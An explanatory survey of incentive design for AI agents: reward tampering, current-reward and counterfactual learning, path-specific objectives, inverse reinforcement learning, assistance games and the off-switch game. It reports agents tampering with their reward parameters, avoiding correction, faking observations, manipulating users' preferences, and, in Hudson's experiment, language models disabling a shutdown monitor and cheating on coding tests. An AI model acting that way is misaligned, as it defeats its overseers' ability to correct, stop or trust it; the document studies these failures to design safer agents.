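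If every causal path from a variable X to the agent's payoff passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from changing X only by making X more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses a fitness tracker to distinguish this incentive from one for direct control. The agent has an incentive to change the user's physical activity for direct control, and to change the step count and the tracker's firmware for information.

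A proof of this kind covers only the variables in the diagram. If the designer had drawn a single arrow from the message to the rating and left out the user's mood, which lies between them, the diagram could not rule out an incentive to change the mood.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare their designs on a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The implemented reward function, meaning the program that actually computes the reward, has two adjustable parameters. At time $t$ it pays

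$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the parameters to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Two other squares hold these parameters, and stepping on either square flips its parameter between −1 and +1. The agent can therefore tamper by avoiding the user's square or by stepping on the parameter squares.

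A standard agent, which maximises the rewards it will receive, sets both reward parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. Its diagram contains the path $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$, from an action through the next reward function to the next reward. The user wants it to earn reward only by changing the state of the grid, along the path $A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$. Everitt and colleagues worked out by reasoning what an optimal agent of each design would do, and left experiments to later work.

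### Judging the future by the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to predict future states and score them all with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, in an episode of $m$ steps, it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

In what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimisation, an agent scores its plans with its current reward function (RF), so changing its future reward function does not directly raise the score. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea for Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

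The agent still adopts a new objective whenever its reward function changes, so it may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. The design has two versions, which treat this time inconsistency differently.

The "TI-considering" version plans for it. This agent knows that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in force. It can therefore affect its present score along the path $A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$, where the present reward function computes the final reward. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions:

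- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, so the agent learns nothing from it about how the world will behave.
- It is state-based, so the score at each step depends on the state of the world and not on what the reward function has become by then.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent's only possible incentive regarding its reward function is to preserve it. On the grid, the agent avoids the parameter squares, but it also avoids the user and gathers rocks.

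The "TI-ignoring" version chooses each action as though its present reward function would also govern all its later ones, so no path leads through the future reward function to the score. If the reward function is private and state-based, the agent has no incentive to influence it. On the grid, it neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter squares, so the user corrects it on the way and it gathers diamonds. This good result depends partly on the layout, because an agent that is indifferent to correction has no reason to seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on gathering rocks.

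Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the versions to the designer. The TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while the TI-ignoring agent leaves the user free to change it. If the designer doesn't choose, the training algorithm may determine which version results. Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce TI-considering ones.

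The assumptions can fail in practice. If other parties can inspect the agent's reward function, it is no longer private, and the agent may alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to tampering would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may tamper to see the reaction.

### Current-reward optimisation in trained agents

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a form of current-reward optimisation into ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Their agent treats each new experience as a possible change to its values. When an action brings a reward that its reward model did not predict, the agent makes two temporary copies of its networks. It trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both policies and scores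 them with its current reward model and estimates of long-run value. It keeps the experience only if learning from it would not lower the score.

Their guarantee depends on how accurate the score is. Suppose it lies within $\epsilon$ of the true expected return for both policies. The difference between the two scores is then off by at most $2\epsilon$, so the agent rejects any experience that would lower its true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than that. The guarantee is strong if the agent already has a good idea of the intended task, but almost disappears if it doesn't.

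The team tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch makes each rock appear to give a reward of +10 although its true value is −1. Ordinary learners exploited such flaws, while the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

In the gridworld experiments, the agents first practised in a safe copy of the environment without the exploit. In one task, 300 training steps of practice were enough to prevent hacking in every run, but agents with no practice did no better than ordinary learners. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences, the same problem the TI-considering agent has with its rocks. They also tested a simpler agent, with the reward model frozen after practice and no screening.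 It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed where the frozen model contained errors. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning the reward function under good conditions.

Hudson worked on the opposite worry, that an agent will protect a reward function that people want to change. Hudson's agent attaches to every action a choice to refuse updates ($i = 0$) or accept them ($i = 1$), and its reward is

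$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}(i = 1).$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the return the agent would expect under its original goal $G$ if it took the action and refused updates. If it accepts updates, it still receives this amount, plus a small bonus $\delta$. Taking extra steps to block an update would use up time and gain the agent nothing. Hudson proves that the agent performs as well on its original goal as before, until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal.

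Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing the tests and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, because the transformation allows a bad goal to be corrected but does not improve it. The goal was given only in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that training would instil it.

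### Learning a hidden reward directly

A current-reward agent makes no use of what the user might say next. A direct learner treats the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, as a hidden fact, and treats whatever the user says or does as data about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[R(S_t; \Theta_*) \mid s_{1:m}, d_{1:m}, a_{1:m-1}\big],$$

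where $s$, $d$ and $a$ are the states, data and actions of the whole episode. It forms its beliefs by Bayes' rule, from a prior over $\Theta_*$ and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data under each possible $\Theta_*$.

No arrow leads into $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot change it, and the learning is uninfluenceable. The agent can still affect the data. Everitt and colleagues adapt their three assumptions: the data are private to the agent, they carry information only about the intended reward, and the rewards do not depend on them. Every path from the data to a reward then runs through the agent's later actions. The agent's only possible incentive to affect the data is therefore to make them more informative about what the user wants.

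On the grid, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, even if the user is in a far corner, and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the learner would not revise its beliefs based on what that source told it.

The design is easy to implement incorrectly. A programmer might have the agent make its best guess at $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and score the future with that guess. Everitt and colleagues point out that this produces a TI-ignoring agent, because the guess leaves out what the agent would learn later.

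The likelihood is a harder problem. The agent cannot learn this model of people from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply the model. A common choice treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This does not describe people the agent has misled or pressured. If the travel assistant's model leads it to assume that every "yes" is sincere, it will treat the answer to a leading question as good evidence that the user prefers low prices. A faulty model can also lead the agent to dismiss a sound correction as uninformative.

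### The reward that would have resulted

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate another approach with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its target, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward function itself. The approach is to tell the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own writing about what would otherwise have been there.

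The same device makes any learning process $\rho$ uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and asks, for each possible environment $\mu$, which reward function the process would have selected if the agent had followed $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on the agent's actual actions. The counterfactual agent in the career gridworld was an example of this design.

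Everitt and colleagues write the objective as $\sum_t R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state the agent actually brings about and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function the user would have put in place if the agent had followed a safe default policy. Under the same three assumptions as for the TI-considering agent, the agent's only possible incentive to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. In the grid example, suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them.

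This design avoids the hand-written likelihood. The agent can observe updates to a reward function and so learn what causes them, provided that the same causes operate in the actual and counterfactual worlds. However, the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose the travel assistant's default is to book nothing. The user sees a booking with an eleven-hour layover and says never to do that again. Had the assistant booked nothing, the user would have had no reason to mention layovers, so the complaint does not count.

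Both the direct learner and the counterfactual learner still have an incentive to gather information. This is often desirable, but the incentive doesn't limit how they do it, so an agent might forcefully interrogate the user about their preferences. However, an agent that expects its reward function to change can plan for several possibilities at once, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs, so that the agent learns about the user's wishes but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent this.

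### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward function uses only this view. The agent can add fake diamonds to the view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most observed reward by filling the view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

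A reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations as input can prevent this, for instance by giving reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, but a designer who knew that policy would have little need to train an agent. Bill Hibbard's more practical idea is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still represent where the real diamonds are. If the agent is TI-ignoring, it has no incentive to distort the model that produces its beliefs, as long as that model is private and the reward function stays fixed. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

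Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a gridworld where stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their agent avoided the bucket only when they gave it an environment model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat many of these designs as cases of one method. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, and so is the program that computes the reward. The agent should count the effects of its actions on its return except those that pass through the delicate part, $Z$. It therefore maximises

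$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

the return it would get from action $a$, with policy $\pi$ choosing its later actions, if $Z$ developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. The designer can estimate that development by simulating a trusted policy, by applying a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or by holding $Z$ at its present value. Current-reward optimisation holds the reward function at its present value, and counterfactual learning simulates a default policy.

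In one demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10. A person blocks the short way, but the agent can barge them into the river. A standard agent does so and scores 10. A path-specific agent, which treats the person's position (the delicate state) as fixed, takes the long way and scores 1. If it makes random moves a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then it takes the short way. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them. The path-specific objective does not penalise the accident, whereas training an agent to avoid side effects would.

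Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles and earns a point for every click. The simulation makes users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. With users' preferences as the delicate state, the path-specific versions had no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. They slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

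Removing the incentive therefore makes people safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning it is seldom harmed unless someone is trying to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say earlier designs of this kind rely on the same assumption without acknowledging it. They know of no way to prove stability, though a single bad outcome can disprove it. The objective is also hard to compute. Beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure an effect only along chosen paths, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions about causes.

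Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised a related objection in the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives*. Researchers who work on the diagrams replied, agreeing that an agent with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. This influence can be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose present views make them most interested in the articles that would radicalise them. A recommender that ignores its effect on the user's views will still show those articles, because they get the most clicks.

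## Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning, like the direct learner, needs its designer to supply a rule that links what people want to what they do.

### From bookings to a reward function

Ng and Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner starts with a record of what a person did in each situation and a description of the environment, which lists the available actions and where each one leads. The designer adds a model of how people choose. For each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how probable the record would be if the person had that reward function and chose as the model assumes. It then picks the candidate that fits best or, in the Bayesian version, gives every candidate a probability.

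If the model says that people always choose the best action, a single slip can rule out the person's real reward function. The usual alternative is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking $a$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect choice.

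Suppose the user of the travel assistant chooses between a cheap flight and a comfortable one. If the user cares mainly about price, the cheap flight is worth 3 to them and the comfortable one 1. With $\beta = 1$, they book the cheap flight with probability $e^3/(e^3 + e^1)$, or 88%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 73%, and with $\beta = 3$ it is above 99%. If the user cares mainly about comfort, the values are reversed, and at $\beta = 1$ the user books the cheap flight 12% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds and sees one cheap booking therefore assigns 88% probability to the user caring mainly about price. A second cheap booking raises this to 98%.

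These probabilities depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value, so a user with a strong preference who books carelessly can leave the same record as a user with a mild preference who books carefully.

### Recorded and reactive demonstrators

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical setting in which the learner only observes the expert and cannot influence what the expert does. If the assistant learns only from bookings the user made before it was switched on, it cannot change those bookings, so its learning process is uninfluenceable.

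Old records may still show the influence of an earlier system. In the feedback loop described in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommendation makes a user more likely to rate an item, the system infers the user's preferences from the ratings, and those preferences determine the next recommendations. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports that repeated cycles make users behave more alike and leave some with worse choices. The influence may be partly reversible. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) gives assumptions under which a single snapshot of the ratings is enough to separate users' own preferences from the recommender's effect.

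If the demonstrator reacts to the system, the system can directly influence the evidence it learns from. Suppose the assistant now learns from bookings made through its own search page, and it puts the comfortable flight on a second page that the user opens one time in five. A user who prefers comfort will book the cheap flight about 82% of the time, mostly because they don't see the other one. If the assistant assumes that the user always sees both flights, it will treat each cheap booking as 7.4-to-1 evidence that the user cares more about price. After twenty bookings, it will be almost certain that this user prefers the cheap flight, even though they prefer the comfortable one.

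This learning process is riggable. If an assistant starts with even odds on the two standards and shows an honest page, its odds stay even on average. By hiding comfortable flights, it can make the price standard, under which it expects to score 9 instead of 4, almost certain for every user. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an everyday example of this error, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

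The remedy is to include the system's actions in the model of how the person chooses. An assistant that accounted for how rarely the user opens the second page would treat a cheap booking as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, and would eventually learn that the user prefers comfort. It could still affect the bookings, but it could not expect to steer its conclusion about what the user prefers.

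*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) presents a learner of this kind. A simulated person steers a cart through a grid of locked doors towards three rewards whose locations only the person knows. The learner unlocks two doors at a time, so it decides which maze the person has to solve. It interprets each route as a choice made in that maze. After a few rounds it cooperated much better than a learner that had seen the person in only one maze. It also learned more from routes through new mazes than from further routes through the same one.

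A robot can also steer people towards situations that reveal their goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) looked for states in which people with different goals would make different next moves. For example, pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so a robot that helps to cook learns little from watching someone mix it. The robot plans several steps ahead and weighs progress on the task against how much the person's next move would reveal. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. Its incentive to make the data more informative is the benign one that Everitt and colleagues allowed a direct learner. The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of possible goals and that the person's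 goal stays the same throughout the task, so the robot would misread someone whose goal changed because of its steering.

People may also react to being observed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the person and the robot as players in one game. It says designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the system what they want.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

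A learner that cannot influence its target may still be unable to identify it. Ng and Russell described the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found it to be large. It always includes functions that give the same reward for everything, because they make every action optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested taking the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this is no evidence that the chosen function is right.

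Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves behaviour unchanged, so an assistant that optimised the rescaled rewards would make the same bookings.

Other ambiguities matter because they concern why the person acted. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a person who chooses noisily, as in the Boltzmann model, and assumed that the learner knows the exact probability of every choice. They proved that the reward functions consistent with a policy $\pi$ are those of the form

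$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of noise, $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The function $v$ gives the long-run value of each state and can be anything. With ten states and two actions in each, the reward function has twenty unknown numbers. The policy supplies one number per state, so ten remain free.

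Inverse reinforcement learning cannot determine from a user's behavior alone how much of an action's value is immediate and how much comes later. A user who keeps booking the night train may enjoy sleeping on trains or may want to arrive early. An assistant that guesses wrong will still book the right train until the timetable changes and the night train starts arriving at noon.

Cao and colleagues also showed that a learner can remove this ambiguity and recover the reward function up to an added constant if it observes behavior under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked necessary and sufficient condition for the environments to differ enough. A learner may not need to identify the reward function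 this precisely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to compute an optimal policy.

A learner that can influence the demonstrator can create the different environments itself. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if the person responds optimally and the learner can produce any dynamics it likes, then in some environment the person's response rules out every reward function except the true one and its rescaled and shifted versions. They call the assumption about dynamics very strong. Being able to rearrange someone's choices let the travel assistant mislead itself, but it can also resolve ambiguities that no amount of passive observation in one environment would.

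### Values and mistakes

All these results assume that the designer knows how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$ is whatever turns it into behaviour, including every bias and error. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that gives a compatible pair, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because $\pi$ already covers every situation.

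Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice holds a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. We would normally look at how Alice behaves elsewhere to decide between them, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we interpret that behaviour using assumptions about people that we did not get from observation.

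One might hope that the true explanation is the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three useless explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to follow $\pi$.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes at each moment.
- The person wants to avoid doing what $\pi$ prescribes and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

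Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$, and each of these three adds only a few lines of code to it. A realistic account also has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use such cases to support their conjecture that the realistic account is more complex. They prove, assuming only a reasonable programming language, that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its negative. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does a person who wants the opposite of $R$ but always plans as if they wanted $R$, and describing that person takes barely more code.

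The Boltzmann formula shows the same symmetry. A user with $\beta = -1$ who values comfort at 3 and price at 1 books the cheap flight 88% of the time, just like the price-minded user with $\beta = 1$. Designers exclude the first user by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational that no observation could supply. The assumption is sensible here, and people often agree about one another's motives, so they must share many such assumptions, but it is difficult to write down enough of them. A Boltzmann learner treats mistakes as random, so it will interpret a mistake that a user makes every time as a preference.

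A system that correctly identified a person's reward function could still have an incentive to control that person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can take over a person's decisions. If the person is not fully rational, the system can increase the person's own reward by turning them into a perfect maximiser of it. Their formalism has no term for self-determination, so it includes no penalty for taking that away.

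### Demonstrators who are still learning

People make fewer mistakes at a task as they practise, which a fixed $\beta$ does not describe. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested how much this matters with simulated demonstrators on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions. When the observer assumed a learning demonstrator had fixed habits, its confidence in the true reward function barely rose above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Observers that modelled learning usually did much better, even if they got the details of the learning rule wrong.

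A demonstrator who is still learning can also reveal more about their preferences than an expert. In one example, a person chooses between two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent, so the expert's choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A novice who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can be guaranteed to find out about a learner's reward function. The learner acts for $T$ steps and sees the rewards, while the observer sees only the actions and must predict the reward function at every step. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A "no-regret" learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. The other kind makes Boltzmann choices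 based on an estimate of the rewards that converges to the truth.

| What the prediction has to match | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The probability of every choice | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed, with conditions |

An observer watching a no-regret learner can predict that the learner's last action is the best one. If the learner's total loss is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $1 + f(T)$. With several states, the observer predicts the last action the learner took in each state, and its loss is at most the number of states plus $f(T)$.

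The impossibility proof uses a learner that always repeats one action. The learner has no regret if that action is the only good one or if all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same behavior in both cases. It can infer that no other action is better, but not whether the others are worse, so its total error grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one of the two cases.

A Boltzmann learner sometimes takes inferior actions, and it takes worse ones less often. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and inverts the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards. If a user with $\beta = 1$ books the cheap flight 88 times in 100 and the alternative otherwise, the difference in value is $\log(88/12)$, or about 2. If the learner's own total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks to zero. The guarantee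 holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it weakens if any action is rare. The observer must also know $\beta$, and it can recover the rewards only up to an added constant.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film service whose user samples several genres before settling on thrillers. Their guarantees cover an observer that only watches, but a film service also chooses which genres to show the user, so it influences what the user discovers even if the user's tastes don't change. The researchers leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the learner.

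## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which the user and the learner share a reward and the user can also teach the learner, whereas a passive observer has to learn from whatever the user happens to do. Researchers now call the wider class of such models assistance games.

### The rules

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player and a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of the next state after the human takes action $a^H$ and the robot takes action $a^R$. The reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, depends on a parameter $\theta$. Before the first move, a starting state and a value of $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive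 the same reward.

The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of $\theta$. An inverse reinforcement learner that copied a coffee drinker's reward function would try to drink coffee, whereas the robot in this game would make coffee for the human.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Someone with $\theta = 0.49$ who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to act this way would conclude only that $\theta$ is below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they earn only 1.00, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50.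 In the best equilibrium, everyone with $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each.

The robot's current belief about $\theta$ is all it needs to remember from the past, which makes the best pair of policies easier to compute than in most games with hidden information. The computation is still hard because a planner must consider what the human would do under every possible $\theta$, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible values. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed an exponential factor from the calculation and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

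### A target that the rules put out of reach

The transition rule changes the state of the world but never $\theta$, so the robot cannot change its target. Its learning is therefore uninfluenceable, like any direct learner's. But the fixed $\theta$ is an assumption of the model that nobody has proved true of people. The game does not describe Alice if an assistant's soothing changes what she wants to eat.

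The robot can still affect the evidence. Its actions change the state, so they change what the human sees and which options the human has. The human's policy may also depend on everything the robot has done so far.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, discussed the fixed parameter $\theta$ on the podcast AXRP (2021). If $\theta$ is a settled standard of what is good for a person overall, it may be reasonable to treat it as fixed, but not to assume that the person knows it from the start. If $\theta$ is how the person feels from day to day, their behaviour reflects it more directly, but it changes. A later model, the assistive multi-armed bandit, drops the assumption that people know their own reward. For example, a visitor who has never tried tea or coffee has to sample both to learn which they prefer, so the assistant should not take the first cup they choose as their preference.

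### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-round assistance game to analyze when a robot has a reason to let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the travel assistant has found a non-refundable flight that is equally likely to be worth +4 or −2 to the user. If it books the flight without asking, it can expect

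$$\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(-2) = 1.$$

If it asks a user who never makes mistakes, the user approves the good booking and stops the bad one, so asking is worth $\tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(0) = 2$. Now let the user give the wrong answer with probability $e$. Asking is then worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4(1-e) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2e) = 2 - 3e.$$

This is more than 1 only if $e$ is below one third. If the user answers at random, asking is worth 0.5, because the answer blocks good bookings as often as bad ones.

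Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version for a perfectly rational human. The robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring gives the robot free, reliable information, which cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average.

An assistant that grows more confident has less to gain from asking. Let $p$ be its probability that the flight is worth +4. For $p$ above one third, asking beats booking only if

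$$e < \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

| Assistant's confidence that the flight is good | Value of booking at once | Value of asking a perfect user | Asking wins if the user's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 3.94 | 3.96 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | Never |

A fully confident assistant is indifferent if the user is perfect and prefers not to ask if there is any chance of a mistake, because it expects every veto to be wrong. The paper derives the same trade-off for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring is

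$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ measures how quickly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As the variance shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, leaving only the cost of being overruled.

Sometimes the robot should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is also a poor way to secure deference. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

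In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues objected that the original off-switch game treats an irrational human as a fixed formula instead of a player, and they extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utility from a signal the human sends about their preferences. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot again leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, including when some of the human's options are incomparable.

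### Robots with the wrong model

All these results assume that the robot is uncertain about the right things. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a strength or a flaw that such robots sometimes disobey.

On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described work with Smitha Milli on a repeated version of the game. In each round the human recommends one of ten actions, and the robot may follow the advice or choose for itself. If the robot's model includes everything the human cares about, a robot that weighs the advice does better than one that always obeys, because people make mistakes. Irrelevant features in the model do little harm, since the robot learns to ignore them. But if relevant features are missing, the robot can become confidently wrong and may even disobey in the first round. If the human recommends sacrificing something the robot can measure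 for something it can't, the recommendation will look like an error to the robot. Hadfield-Menell therefore favours obedience, at least for a long initial period, when designers doubt they have identified the relevant features.

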